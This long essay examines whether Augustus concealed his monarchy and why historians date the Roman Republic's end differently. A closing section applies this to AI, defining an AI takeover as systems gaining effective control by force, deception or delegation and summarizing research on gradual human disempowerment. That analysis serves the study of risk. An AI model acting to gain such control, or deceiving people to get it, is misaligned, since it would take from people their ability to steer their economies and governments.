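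Velleius Paterculus comes closest to the official version that modern historians have in mind. He says that when Augustus returned to Rome, the laws recovered their force, the courts their authority and the Senate its dignity, the magistrates' power went back to its old limits, and Augustus brought back "the old traditional form of the *res publica*". The only exception he mentions is the addition of two praetors to the existing eight. He had served as an officer in Augustus' army and must have known about the provincial command, so he can hardly have left it out by accident. Yet in the same passage he describes the *princeps* urging the leading men to adorn the city, so he saw no conflict between having a *princeps* and keeping the old form of the state. His list of benefits also includes farming, religion and secure property, which suggests that, like the widower, he was mainly contrasting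 the new times with the civil wars.

### The verdicts of later writers

The writers who plainly call the regime a monarchy wrote later, knowing that Caligula and Nero had followed Augustus. The earliest is Seneca, the philosopher and tutor to Nero, who was a boy or a young man when Augustus died. In *On Mercy*, which he addressed to Nero in AD 55–56, he says that Caesar had long ago bound himself so closely to the *res publica* that the two could not be separated without ruining both. Ovid had already equated the two, but as a joke. The historians Robert Morstein-Marx and Nathan Rosenstein, in a passage that Lane cites, find in Seneca the first reasonably clear idea of the Principate as a monarchy that differed in kind from what came before.

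Tacitus gives the fullest account of what people said. He writes in the *Annals* that after Augustus' funeral, thoughtful men both praised and condemned his career. His defenders argued that duty to his adoptive father and the breakdown of law had forced him into civil war. They said that once Lepidus had grown idle and Antony had been ruined by his passions, rule by one man was the only remedy left. Yet Augustus had governed under the name of *princeps*, not as king or dictator. They added that the frontiers were secure, Rome was magnificent, and he had used force in only a few cases, to keep the peace for everyone else.

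His critics said that duty was a pretext and that he had wanted power from the start. He had raised a private army as a youth and extorted a consulship. The state had given him troops to fight Antony, and he had turned them against it. He had tricked Sextus Pompey with a false peace, Lepidus with false friendship, and Antony with treaties and a marriage. The peace that followed had been bloody, with armies lost in Germany and men such as Murena and Egnatius Rufus executed at Rome. They also accused him of choosing Tiberius as his successor to make himself look better by comparison.

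Neither group says that Augustus restored the Republic. The defenders say that Rome needed one man in charge and that he chose a modest title. The critics accuse him of repeatedly deceiving his rivals in the civil wars, but never of tricking the Senate in 27 BC into thinking it ruled. Tacitus composed both speeches a century later, and he may have left out a third group, naive enough to believe in the restoration, because it did not interest him. Still, exposing pretence was his favourite subject, so he had good reason to include such a trick if he had found one in the tradition.

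Suetonius writes in *The Life of Augustus, 28* that Augustus twice considered restoring the Republic but never did. He first thought of it after Antony's defeat, remembering that Antony had often blamed him for preventing it. He decided that he would not be safe as a private citizen and that it would be risky to let many people control the state, so he kept control himself. Suetonius thought the results were as good as the intentions, or possibly better.

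Cassius Dio is the bluntest source. In *Roman History, 53.17*, he says that the power of the people and Senate passed entirely to Augustus, and that from then on Rome had "strictly speaking, a monarchy". The Romans hated the word, so emperors took the titles of the old offices and a different power from each. As proconsuls they commanded, as censors they inspected people's morals, and as holders of the tribunician power they could block other officials. Dio thought they did this to make it seem that all their power had been granted to them. This is less damning of Augustus than it sounds, because the Senate and people really had granted him nearly all of his power. If this misled anyone, it was by making it seem that the Senate and people could have refused.

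Dio also describes how the senators reacted to Octavian's offer to resign in January 27 BC. A few knew what he intended and applauded at the right moments. Of the rest, some suspected him and admired the trick, while others believed him and marvelled at his decision. The believers who liked the idea were too frightened to show it, and those who suspected him were afraid to say so or did not want to. Dio writes that they all either had to believe him or pretended to.

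This is the only ancient passage that describes people falling for the performance, and Dio cannot have known what senators were thinking more than two centuries earlier. He is also inconsistent about Octavian's intentions. He has Octavian stage the scene in one book, but Cassius Dio's *Roman History*, 52.1, says Octavian had planned to lay down his arms and hand over the state until he consulted Agrippa and Maecenas. Dio then gives Agrippa a long speech against monarchy and Maecenas one for it, both of which he must have written himself. His picture of the Senate is an experienced senator's shrewd guess about how such meetings work. It is probably most reliable in showing that men who saw through an emperor would keep quiet, which Dio knew from experience.

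### What people could see, and what they could not

People's actions are better evidence of what Romans understood than Dio's guesses. On the night after Octavian became Augustus, the Tiber flooded the lower parts of Rome, and soothsayers concluded that he would hold the whole city in his power. Around the same time Sextus Pacuvius, a tribune, whose office had been created to protect citizens against the powerful, stood up in the Senate and consecrated himself to Augustus in the Spanish manner, in which followers vowed their lives to their leader. When Augustus stopped him, he ran outside and made the crowd do the same, and then the people he met in the streets. He later announced that he would leave Augustus as much as his own son. He had little to leave and, according to Dio, hoped to receive more in return, which he did. Pacuvius, at least, had noticed that Augustus now held power.

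When Augustus recovered from his illness in 23 BC, he brought his will into the Senate and offered to read it aloud, to prove that he had named no successor. Some had expected him to choose Marcellus. The senators would not let him read it. On paper, Augustus could no more leave his position to an heir than a consul of the old Republic could, since his command had a fixed term and his consulship would end with the year. His offer to read the will shows that he, like the senators, was thinking of an inheritance that no law recognised.

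It became harder for Romans to see how Augustus reached his decisions. Julius Caesar, as consul in 59 BC, had arranged for the Senate's proceedings to be published, and Suetonius lists ending this practice among Augustus' innovations. Clerks still kept minutes, which Tacitus later used, but citizens outside the Senate could no longer read who had spoken for or against a measure.

Dio's complaint about secrecy after 27 BC goes further. Under the Republic, he says, officials reported everything to the Senate and people, even distant events, so everyone heard the news and many recorded it. Those writers were often frightened or biased, but readers could check their accounts against one another and against the public records. Afterwards, people suspected the authorities of shaping whatever they published to suit the ruler and his associates. Rumours spread about things that had never happened,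 while real events went unnoticed. Dio admits that the empire's size was also to blame. He therefore reports the published version, true or not, and adds his own opinion where he has grounds for one.

If Dio is right, Romans after 27 BC knew less about why the government acted and whether its announcements were true. His account of the plot of Caepio and Murena shows the effect. But this kind of secrecy does not hide who rules, because people who distrust an announcement for suiting the man in power already know who he is.

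A second kind of silence, the loss of books, affects modern historians more than it did the Romans. Cremutius Cordus wrote a history of Augustus' achievements that praised Brutus and Cassius, and Augustus himself read it without taking action. Under Tiberius, Cremutius made an enemy of Sejanus, the commander of the Guard. Prosecutors could find no other fault in the old man's conduct, so they tried him for the book. According to Cassius Dio (*Roman History*, 57.24), they forced him to take his own life. The Senate ordered his books burned. The case suggests that a writer could say quite a lot under Augustus, but that later censors had a chance to destroy it. Tacitus adds that good historians wrote about the Augustan age until growing flattery deterred them. The works of Velleius and Augustus survive, but no history by a hostile contemporary does. The lack of a surviving text from 20 BC that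 calls Augustus a monarch is therefore poor evidence that nobody thought he was one.

### How modern historians have argued about it

Modern historians have disagreed mainly about whether the legal forms mattered. *El princeps y la constitución* (Robertson, 2014), a survey of the debate, begins with Mommsen, who approached the Principate as a lawyer. Mommsen classed the Triumvirate with Sulla's dictatorship as an emergency office for remaking the state. Its holder had unlimited power and decided for himself when the work was done, so the office was both "unconstitutional, if you like" and constitutional. In January 27 BC the last triumvir declared the work finished and put a new order into force. Mommsen called this order a dyarchy, or rule by two, because it divided power between the Senate and the *princeps*. He could point to the division of the provinces between them, and to the principle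 that authority legally returned to the Senate when an emperor died.

On this view Augustus had no need to disguise anything, because the published arrangement was the real one. Mommsen himself had doubts, conceding that the emperor was always the stronger partner and that limits as wide as his differed little in practice from no limits. He also thought that "government by the Senate and people" was almost as empty a phrase under Augustus as "government by the people" had been when the Senate dominated the Republic. This is a useful warning against comparing Augustus with an ideal Republic that never existed. But the dyarchy failed when it was tested in AD 41. After Caligula's murder, authority should have returned to the Senate, but the Guard chose the next emperor.

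In a 1903 lecture, Eduard Meyer asked why Augustus, who had won every war and could have had any honour he liked, turned some down and moved towards republican forms. Meyer answered that Augustus sincerely wanted to restore the Senate's dignity, but that the Senate could not cope with an empire, so he had to step in wherever it failed, until he overshadowed everything else. Frank Adcock, writing in 1934, rejected the term "dyarchy" and held that Augustus and the Senate had divided the work but never the power. He added that the only practicable alternative to one *princeps* was another *princeps*.

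Meyer's account explains Augustus's return of provinces and refusal of the dictatorship better than a theory of pure pretence does, but his promotion of his family is harder to explain this way. According to Tacitus, Augustus pretended to be reluctant but badly wanted his grandsons Gaius and Lucius to be designated consuls while they were still minors, and after their deaths he had Tiberius presented to all the armies as his partner. A man who regretted that the Senate could not manage without him might have trained several able senators instead of looking for an heir as Augustus did.

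Ronald Syme changed the argument in 1939 with *The Roman Revolution*. He finished it while Hitler and Mussolini were in power and the Soviet Union had Stalin's new constitution on paper, and he had little patience with legal forms. He studied who had gained office, land and good marriages from the civil wars, and concluded that Augustus' faction had taken over the state and kept the old institutions as a façade. He called Augustus "a chill and mature terrorist", but granted that Augustus, in his ambition, had saved the Roman people. Historians often cite the book for the view that the Republic after 27 BC was a sham, but Syme wrote near its beginning that "Contemporaries were not deceived" and that domination is just as effective when veiled. Syme thought the façade had misled later generations, especially the constitutional historians he was attacking.

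E. T. Salmon complained in 1956 that the reaction against Mommsen had reached "ludicrous lengths". Syme's approach does not clearly explain why Augustus took so much trouble over the forms if they fooled nobody, or why the prospect of a consulship could still cause murders in the streets in 19 BC. Robertson observes that historians in calmer times have tended to stress the rules, and that each has seen Augustus partly through his own situation. Meyer compared Augustus with the king of Prussia, and the Italian historian Guglielmo Ferrero compared him with the president of the United States. These comparisons don't prove either historian wrong, but they are a reason not to trust a picture of Augustus just because it seems natural.

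In the 1970s Fergus Millar and Edwin Judge questioned whether Augustus ever claimed to have restored a republican constitution, as both sides had assumed. Millar argued in *Triumvirate and Principate* (1973) that the assemblies, magistrates and Senate had kept working under the triumvirs, so they did not need to be revived, and that people at the time recognised Augustus's rule as a monarchy. Judge asked in the title of a 1974 essay whether the "restored Republic" was a modern illusion. The wording of the ancient texts supports them, since Augustus says "transferred" and the word in the inscription of 29 BC is "preserved". If they are right, critics are wrong to accuse Augustus of lying about a restoration, because he never claimed one.

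Their case is strong for Augustus' own words and weaker for what others said. The gold coin, which scholars published only in 1999, shows that the mint used the word "restored" in 28 BC, though only of laws and rights. Velleius, writing some fifty-five years after the settlement, under the second emperor, described bringing back the old form of the *res publica*. He can hardly have meant only that the state was in good order again, so at least one first-century writer did claim that the old system had returned.

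Other scholars doubt that Augustus founded a constitution. Erich Gruen stresses that the Principate was never an office. Gregory Rowe, in *Reconsidering the Auctoritas of Augustus* (2013), argues that historians have read far too much into Augustus's famous sentence about his authority by treating it as a definition of the whole regime. Cooley shares their doubts. If there was no hidden constitution, then one version of the deception theory is wrong, the one in which Augustus had a blueprint for monarchy and covered it up. The simpler complaint, that one man ended up with the powers of many, could still be true.

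Lane's comparison with "autocratic legalism" again suggests concealment. Scheppele wrote in 2018 that leaders who use legal methods "can hide their autocratic designs" behind them, and Lane concludes that legality by itself does not guarantee freedom. The Roman evidence supports Lane's conclusion, but concealment fits the Roman case less well. A modern leader gains by concealment because voters or judges who noticed in time might still stop him. By 27 BC nobody at Rome had an army to match Octavian's. He could safely have let every senator see what he was doing, and the lawful form would still have made it easier for proud men to obey.

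### Weighing the three claims

There is very little evidence that Augustus fooled people about who ruled. The claim depends on Dio's guess about the senators of 27 BC and on treating Velleius as a typical reader of official language. The crowd that demanded a dictator in 22 BC, the senators who expected Marcellus to inherit, and Ovid's joke are all evidence against it.

Romans may well have been wrong about how long Augustus's command would last. In January 27 BC he promised to return the provinces in ten years, or sooner if he pacified them early, and he returned two of them within five years. Antony had also promised before Actium to give up power if he won, so the idea that a winner might step down was familiar. A senator who expected the command to end in 18 BC would have been wrong but reasonable, and would have had a good reason to wait rather than conspire. If Augustus deceived anyone,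 it was probably about this, but nobody can show that he did so deliberately, because nobody knows what he intended in 27 BC.

The evidence much better supports the claim that people knew what had happened and preferred peace. Tacitus says that the surviving nobles gained wealth and office through servility, and liked the safety of the present better than the dangers of the past. The provinces did not object either, because under the old system great men had fought over them, governors had robbed them, and the courts had been open to force, favour and bribes. Tacitus reports that as Augustus was dying, a few people talked to no purpose about the blessings of liberty, more feared war, and some wanted it. By far the largest number gossiped about which of the possible heirs would be the worst master, which suggests that they took monarchy for granted.

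The word "preferred" needs some care, because Tacitus prefaces his remark about the nobles by saying that the boldest men had already died in battle or in the proscriptions. He is describing the preference of survivors who had watched what happened to the rest. Nobody ever asked them which they preferred. The senators voted on each renewal of the command while Augustus controlled the legions, so their votes cannot show how many would have chosen him freely.

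The argument from vocabulary is partly right. Morstein-Marx and Rosenstein, who think the old *res publica* changed into the new one mostly unnoticed, point out that Romans at the time do not seem to have had separate terms for the two. Only in Tacitus does *res publica* on its own clearly mean the earlier system. But Latin had several words for one-man rule, and Augustus himself used a harsh one when he boasted of freeing the state from the tyranny of a faction. Velleius could also speak of an "old form" of the *res publica*, so he could imagine a new one. The language lacked a polite word for one-man rule. Calling Augustus a king or a tyrant amounted to calling for his death, while calling him *princeps* committed the speaker to nothing.

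In AD 14 Tiberius told the Senate that he was not equal to the whole task of government but would take on whatever part the senators gave him. Asinius Gallus asked which part he wanted. Tiberius paused, then answered that it would be immodest to choose. Gallus saw that Tiberius was angry and hastily explained that he had asked only to make him admit that the state was a single body and needed a single mind to rule it. To get himself out of trouble, Gallus had said openly in the Senate what the Republic's forms are supposed to have hidden. According to Tacitus, the other senators were afraid only of seeming to understand Tiberius.

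The language of shared government remained useful long after anyone could have believed it. When Nero became emperor in AD 54, he told the senators that they would keep their ancient functions while he looked after the armies, and Suetonius says he promised to rule on Augustus' principles. His listeners had lived through Caligula's reign and probably took this as a promise of good behaviour, which was valuable to them as his subjects.

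By then no one alive could compare the arrangement with the one it replaced. Even in AD 14, Tacitus remarks, very few people were left who had seen the Republic. Anyone born after Actium was under forty-five, and a man who had been twenty when Julius Caesar started his civil war in 49 BC would have been eighty-two at Augustus' funeral.

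## Why the end of the Republic has no agreed date

Ancient writers disagreed about when the Republic ended. The Jewish historian Josephus, writing in the AD 90s, put the loss of popular government in 60 or 59 BC, when Pompey, Crassus and Julius Caesar formed a private alliance. Urso (2020) points this out in *‘Ritorno alla monarchia’, tra Cesare e Augusto*, a study of how Cassius Dio described the return to monarchy. Appian, writing some decades later than Josephus, chose the battle of Philippi in 42 BC. Modern historians have added many more dates, and those in the table below span 121 years, from 52 BC to AD 70.

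These historians mostly agree about what happened, but they apply different tests for when the Republic ended. Some look for a change in the formal rules, such as how long a term lasted or who chose the magistrates. Others ask who had effective control, meaning whose wishes prevailed when people disagreed. Still others ask when the Republic could no longer realistically be restored. Restoring it required someone willing to return the armies and the elections to the Senate and people, and able to make the soldiers accept it.

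| Date | Event | Why it might be the end | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 BC | Pompey becomes sole consul | Rules: a consul has no colleague to obstruct him | He took a colleague the same year and left office on time |
| 49 BC | Caesar leads his army into Italy | Control: the Senate cannot make a general obey | Sulla had done the same in 88 BC, and elections later resumed |
| 44 BC | Caesar becomes dictator in perpetuity | Rules: the highest office loses its time limit | Senators killed him within weeks, and the consuls and Senate governed again |
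| 43 BC | A law creates the Triumvirate | Rules: three men can name the magistrates in advance | The law had a five-year limit, and contested elections returned in the 20s |
| 42 BC | Brutus and Cassius lose at Philippi | Way back: no great army still fights for the Republic | A winner could still have restored it, as Antony later promised to do |
| 31 BC | Octavian wins at Actium | Control: no rival can match him | Sulla had also won a civil war, and he resigned |
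| 27 BC | Octavian receives his provinces and the name Augustus | Rules: one man lawfully commands most of the legions | His powers shrank on paper, and the command had a ten-year limit |
| 23 BC | Augustus receives a tribune's powers for life | Rules: one man holds civil power for life without an office | Most Romans noticed only that he was no longer consul |
| 19 BC | Augustus receives a consul's authority, or its symbols | Rules: he regains a consul's standing without an election | The sources disagree about what he received |
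| AD 14 | Tiberius succeeds Augustus | Way back: power passes to an heir and no senator resists | Tiberius already held the main powers by law |
| AD 41 | The Guard makes Claudius emperor | Way back: senators try to restore freedom and fail | The way back may have closed long before |
| AD 69–70 | A law lists Vespasian's powers | Rules: a text sets out the emperor's position | Emperors had used most of these powers for decades |

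### Pompey's year and some earlier endings

The list could start in 88 BC, when Sulla marched on Rome. Flower (2010), in *Roman Republics*, divides the period into six republics with gaps between them, and the last traditional republic ends that year. In her scheme, there was no republic for most of the 80s BC, and the civil war of 83–82 was between "a rogue regime in the city" and a rogue general. Sulla then founded a new republic with a different Senate and different rules for political careers, and the alliance of 60 BC ended it. On this timeline, Augustus did not overthrow a republic, because the last one had ended more than thirty years before the settlement of 27 BC.

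Flower defines a republic by how its politics worked. She complains that historians use "the Republic" to mean only the time when no one man ruled. The complaint is fair, but her own boundaries are not exact. She starts one republic in 300 BC, when plebeians gained access to the priesthoods, and accepts that someone could argue for a law of 287 instead. Her final date is also hard to reconcile with the elections of the 50s BC, which Pompey, Crassus and Caesar could not always control. The voters chose Domitius Ahenobarbus, an open enemy of Caesar, as consul for 54.

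Those elections had broken down by 52 BC, which began without consuls because rioting had prevented the vote. In January the followers of Milo, one of the candidates, killed the popular leader Clodius on the Appian Way, and Clodius' supporters burned down the Senate house while cremating him. Many people wanted Pompey as dictator. The senators remembered Sulla's dictatorship and preferred to have a temporary official put only Pompey's name to the voters, who elected him consul without a colleague. He was already governing Spain through deputies, and he kept that command while he was consul. He also brought soldiers into the city and posted them around the court that tried Milo.

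Rafferty, Vervaet and Dart (2025), in *Competitive Authoritarianism on the Eve of Empire*, use the phrase "Pompeius's New Republic" for the regime of 52 BC, when Pompey was made sole consul. (Flower uses "New Republic" for Sulla's system, which began nearly thirty years earlier.) Political scientists use "competitive authoritarianism" for regimes in which opponents can compete for office but the rulers tilt the contest heavily in their favour. Pompey did tilt the contest, and he combined a consul's power at Rome with a provincial army, as Augustus did later. But 52 BC is a weak end date for the Republic, because after some months Pompey took his father-in-law, Metellus Scipio, as his colleague, and both men left office at the end of the year. There was also an election for the next year's consulship, in which Cato, who had supported making Pompey sole consul, stood and lost.

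The chapter on Pompey appears in *How Republics Die* (2025), whose publisher describes Rome as the only place where long-established popular rule collapsed from internal causes. If that is right, historians have no close parallel from which to borrow a definition of the end. A reviewer in the *Bryn Mawr Classical Review* was struck by how far the Roman case seemed "sui generis" (one of a kind), because so many accidental factors contributed to it. The reviewer also thought the editors had said too little about the differences between Rome and a modern state, such as scale and the Roman practice of voting on laws in person. Historians can still take useful questions from modern models, such as whether opponents could win elections, but the models do not settle which change should count as the end of the Republic.

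### Where the tests give narrow dates

Once historians have chosen a test for the end of the Republic, they can date it quite precisely. If the test is effective control, the end falls between Actium and Antony's death about eleven months later.

But Julius Caesar passes the same test. Lane notes that some scholars put the end of the Republic at his decisive victory in 48 BC or his final one in 45. Anyone who prefers Actium has to add that the control must last, and nobody in 31 BC could have known that Octavian's would. Octavian was thirty-one and often ill. Dio says that Augustus ruled alone for 44 years less thirteen days, a figure Dio could work out only because he knew when Augustus died. Flower compares dividing history into periods to punctuating a sentence, and says historians can do it only with hindsight.

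Formal rules also give exact dates, but each rule gives different ones. If the essential rule was that voters chose the magistrates freely, the Republic ended on 27 November 43 BC, when the assembly created the Triumvirate. It partly resumed in the 20s BC and faded out again between AD 5 and AD 14. If the essential rule was that nobody held supreme power for life, the Republic ended early in 44 BC, resumed within weeks when senators killed Caesar, and ended again in 23 BC. Other rules survived all of this. Tacitus reports that in AD 56, under Nero, a tribune released some rowdy theatre supporters whom a praetor had imprisoned, and the Senate had to settle the quarrel. Tacitus took this as a sign that "some semblance of the republic" remained, in the translation Lane quotes.

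The *Encyclopaedia Britannica*'s timeline dates the end of the Republic to 23 BC, when it says the Senate gave Augustus complete control, "officially ending the Republic". No Roman official announced the Republic's end, and Lane rejects the claim. Augustus may not even have received the tribunician power that year. The historian W. K. Lacey argued in 1985 that Augustus claimed to have held it already, and that in 23 BC he declined only the name of tribune.

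### Did the Republic fall at all?

Robert Morstein-Marx and Nathan Rosenstein think historians should stop looking for the day the Republic ended. In the passage Lane quotes, they write that "in an objective sense the Republic never actually 'fell'". They argue that the metaphor of a fall makes people expect a single catastrophe, whereas the old *res publica* turned into Augustus' version through small, mostly imperceptible steps. Lane also thinks a single date is the wrong thing to look for, and would rather ask how a series of crises turned continuity into change.

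This fits the years after 27 BC very well. A senator who voted in 18 BC to extend the provincial command by five years was doing much what senators had done nine years earlier. It fits the years before 27 much less well, since nobody in Rome could have missed the death lists of 43. Morstein-Marx and Rosenstein could reply that people saw these events without recognising them as the end of a system. They may be right, but a change can have a date even if nobody recognises it at the time. For example, a court may decide years later on which day a company became insolvent, even though its directors noticed nothing and kept trading.

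Santangelo, another historian of Rome, discusses a different reason for doubting that there was a decisive moment. He examines Golden's definition of a crisis, which requires that people have a definite time in which to deal with it. Golden accepts that the Republic's troubles were fatal but considers them open-ended, because the Romans had all the time they needed to resolve them. This may be right about the decline as a whole, but the senators who heard in 43 BC that Octavian was coming with eight legions had only days to respond.

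Slow change causes some of the disagreement. Nobody can say exactly when elections stopped mattering, because voters lost their choice gradually. But much of the 121-year spread would remain even if every event had an exact date, because historians are dating different things. Gradual change causes the most trouble in deciding when the Republic could no longer have been restored, since that depends on what people would have done in situations that mostly never arose.

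### Philippi, and the years between two systems

Appian thought the Republic could no longer be restored after Philippi. He writes that the battle, more than anything else, decided the Romans' form of government, and that "they have not gone back to democracy yet". Brutus and Cassius had gathered about twenty legions, 20,000 cavalry and 200 warships in less than two years. Most of their soldiers had served under Caesar, yet they followed his killers. Appian says they fought for democracy rather than for their own interest, although he considered democracy an attractive name for something generally harmful.

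Dio draws a similar contrast (*Roman History* 47.42). In his account, Brutus' officers spoke to their men about liberty and equality, while the other side promised revenge, the enemy's property and 20,000 sesterces each. The two sides differed less than this suggests, because Brutus and Cassius also paid large bonuses, and Plutarch says that Brutus offered his men two Greek cities to plunder. If Brutus and Cassius had won, they too would have had an enormous army expecting rewards, and it is far from certain that they could have sent it home and restored the Senate's control.

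The defeat of Brutus and Cassius removed the largest force whose leaders said they wanted to restore the Republic. About 14,000 of Brutus' men made terms, and Octavian and Antony divided them between their own armies. Some of the survivors joined Sextus Pompey, who held out in Sicily for another six years. But according to Appian, the nobility and the Senate did not support him as they had supported Brutus and Cassius.

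Cassius Dio's dates look contradictory. Besides Actium and January of 27 BC, he gives 29 BC, when he says the Romans returned to monarchy after 725 years of their history. Some scholars have blamed careless revision or a mixture of sources. Urso thinks Dio was consistent and treated the end of the Republic and the start of the monarchy as separate events, each with two steps. Dio uses almost the same words to report oracles foretelling the end of popular government in his account of 43 BC and again just before Philippi. Urso therefore places Dio's "point of no return" between the creation of the Triumvirate and the deaths of Brutus and Cassius.

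On this reading, the monarchy began in 29 BC, when Octavian took *imperator* as a permanent title indicating supreme power, and was complete in 27, when the Senate approved the new order. Actium was only the starting point for counting the years of his reign. There were about fifteen years between the Republic and the monarchy when Rome was neither.

The repeated oracles are weak evidence, since ancient historians routinely reported omens before a disaster. But Urso also shows that Dio treated the Republic's beginning as gradual too, so Dio evidently did not expect one political system to replace another all at once. In his early books, the Romans limited their magistrates' terms as soon as they had driven out the kings, but took another sixty years to make the two chief magistrates fully equal.

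Cassius Dio is not entirely consistent about why the 30s BC were not a monarchy. He says it was because Octavian and Antony still shared power equally, yet he also says that monarchy is the truest name for the later system even when two or three men held power together. He may have meant that later co-rulers shared one position, whereas Octavian and Antony were rivals who each wanted the whole. Still, it is sensible to separate the question of when the Republic ended from the question of when monarchy began, because a historian who treats them as one has to force the 30s into a system they do not fit.

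### The succession of AD 14

Augustus died on 19 August AD 14. His powers were personal grants and legally ended with him, so the Romans had their first chance in more than forty years to do without a *princeps*. But Tiberius already held the tribunician power, which he had had since AD 4, and shortly before Augustus died a law had given him authority equal to Augustus's over the provinces and armies. To do without a *princeps*, the senators would have had to take powers away from a man who was already using them.

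Tacitus says that Tiberius let the consuls make every first move, "as though he were acting under the old republic" in the translation that Lane quotes. Dio adds that Tiberius proposed dividing the government into three parts (Rome and Italy, the legions, and the remaining subjects of the empire) and keeping only one. Asinius Gallus responded by asking which part Tiberius wanted. A senator could have proposed somebody else for the legions, but no source records that anyone did. Earlier in his account, Tacitus says that the consuls, senators and knights "rushed into servitude".

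The most dangerous challenge came from the legions on the lower Rhine, which mutinied. Some of the soldiers offered to make Germanicus emperor, but he refused. The soldiers were angry about their pay and conditions and had no loyalty to Tiberius, but they wanted to replace him with another member of his family.

Augustus' command had always had an end date, but Tiberius took over in AD 14 without one, and no vote marked the change. According to Suetonius, Tiberius said he would serve until the Senate thought it right to give an old man some rest. Dio reports that when ten years had passed, Tiberius did not ask for a renewal, though the usual festival went ahead. Nobody asked the Senate for a renewal after that.

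### Two days in AD 41

Twenty-six years later, some senators tried to restore the Republic. On 24 January AD 41, officers of the Guard led by Cassius Chaerea murdered Caligula in the palace. The consuls called the Senate to the Capitol because its usual meeting house was named after Julius Caesar's family. Some senators wanted to abolish the memory of the Caesars and pull down their temples. The consul Sentius Saturninus gave a long speech praising liberty. Josephus says that Saturninus was still wearing a ring with Caligula's portrait on it, and that another senator jumped up and pulled it off.

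That evening Chaerea asked the consuls for the password, which had been the emperor's privilege to choose, and they gave him "Liberty". Popular government seemed to have returned, and Josephus remarks that the Romans were in the hundredth year since they had lost it. Urso derives the date of 60 or 59 BC from this remark.

Dio says that some senators wanted popular government and others a monarchy, that those who wanted a monarchy backed different candidates, and that the Senate argued all night without deciding anything. Meanwhile, soldiers looting the palace had found Claudius, Caligula's uncle, hiding in a corner, and the Guard took him to its camp. The consuls ordered him to submit to the Senate and the laws. He stayed in the camp and promised each guardsman 15,000 sesterces, fifteen times what Augustus had left each of them in his will. If the Guard still numbered about 9,000, this came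 to 135 million sesterces, more than a year's basic pay for all the legions of AD 14.

Some soldiers from the city garrison supported the Senate, but by the next day they and a crowd outside were demanding an emperor. Only about a hundred senators came to the new meeting, and some of them wanted to be emperor. The garrison then joined Claudius, and the Senate voted him his powers. Suetonius says that Claudius tried to erase the memory of the two days when people had considered changing the form of government.

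Conditions for restoring the Republic had rarely been better than on the first of those days, when the emperor was dead and the consuls were giving the password. The failure to restore it is good evidence that no realistic way back remained by AD 41, but it does little to show when the last one disappeared. The guardsmen also had their own reason to want an emperor, since their jobs depended on having one to guard.

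A year later, Scribonianus, the governor of Dalmatia, rebelled with two legions and promised to restore the Republic and its old freedom. According to Dio, the soldiers suspected that this would bring back trouble and civil strife, so they stopped listening to him. The revolt ended within five days.

The Senate last commanded a winning army at Mutina in the spring of 43 BC, so restoring the Republic became impossible at some point in the eighty-odd years between that battle and the accession of Claudius. The evidence favours an early date. After Philippi, no commander with a serious chance of winning seems to have fought mainly for the Republic, and the civilians who wanted it could not pay an army to stay out of politics. Octavian might still have given up power after Actium, but another general could then have taken his place, and the Senate would have had little means of stopping him.

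### The position written down

Soldiers briefly revived the Republic's name once more in AD 69. On 1 January, two legions at Mainz refused to renew their oath to the emperor Galba and swore loyalty to the Senate and people of Rome instead. Tacitus, in his *Histories*, describes these as names people had already forgotten. On 3 January the two legions joined a neighbouring army that had proclaimed its own commander, Vitellius, emperor. Tacitus comments that this showed they had not belonged to the Republic on the previous two days either.

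By the end of the year, troops loyal to Vespasian had captured Rome and killed Vitellius. The Senate voted Vespasian all the usual powers of an emperor, and a law followed, probably within weeks. A bronze tablet preserves the end of this law and is the first surviving text to set out the emperor's position. Since the beginning is missing, nobody knows whether the law also conferred the tribunician power and the command of the armies.

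Eight clauses remain. Besides granting the sweeping right to act in the interest of the state, they let Vespasian make treaties with whomever he wished, summon the Senate and put motions to it, and extend the city's sacred boundary. They also gave candidates he recommended special consideration at elections and exempted him from any law that had not bound Augustus, Tiberius or Claudius.

Five of the law's eight clauses cite earlier emperors as precedents, though never Caligula or Nero. The clause on the city boundary cites only Claudius. The drafters evidently gathered powers that different emperors had acquired at different times and gave them all to Vespasian at once. This is the best argument for dating the end of the Republic to AD 69–70, because under this law an emperor's powers were a single set that one man could take over from another.

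The package of powers may be older than the tablet. Suetonius says that in AD 37 the Senate gave Caligula full authority over everything, and a similar law, now lost, could have existed then. The surviving text has the form of an ordinary law passed by the people. It grants powers to one named man, but it does not name a new office or openly create a monarchy.

The last of the eight clauses ratifies everything that Vespasian had done, decreed or ordered before the law passed, as if the people had commanded it. He needed this because the legions in Egypt had sworn allegiance to him on 1 July AD 69, almost six months before the Senate voted him anything. He celebrated that day as the beginning of his reign.

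## How control could pass to AI while human offices remain

Even a Roman emperor depended on soldiers, senators and taxpayers. Several recent writers on AI argue that rulers and institutions have had to take ordinary people into account because they depended on their work and consent. Machines that could do the work would remove much of that need without anyone having to abolish an office or cancel an election.

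People would keep the formal authority to decide but could lose effective control. An AI takeover here means that AI systems acquire most of the effective control over the future, whether by force, by deception or because people lawfully delegate one task after another. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it, for example if automated systems disrupt a food supply that everyone depended on. They also think that control comes in levels and always belongs to someone in particular, so one group may lose it while another keeps it.

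### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how humans could lose influence without a plot by AI systems or a sudden jump in their abilities. The paper argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on people to do nearly all the work, which restrains them even when nobody is voting or striking. If AI did the work instead, that restraint would disappear, and strikes and votes would lose much of their force.

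In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and payments for labour have taken around 60 per cent for over a century. Firms mostly make what ordinary people want because ordinary people earn money and spend it. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to weaken this link. A firm whose managers insisted on approving every purchase and investment would lose business to one that let faster AI systems decide. The expectation of automation could also speed it up, since people would stop training for jobs they thought were about to disappear, leaving employers fewer people to hire.

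Kulveit and colleagues describe two outcomes. In the milder one, people are richer than ever, through shares or state payments, but direct a shrinking part of the economy. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until some cannot afford necessities. The paper also includes a simplified model in which wages rise while machines take over some tasks, then collapse before machines can do every task. If this is right, a good wage would not show workers that their position was safe.

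The economic argument depends heavily on AI replacing people at nearly everything. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved into work the machines couldn't do. Someone using a calculator, for example, still had to know which sum to do. If some large and valuable kind of work stays human, the people who do it will keep some bargaining power, and the milder outcome becomes much more likely than the worse one.

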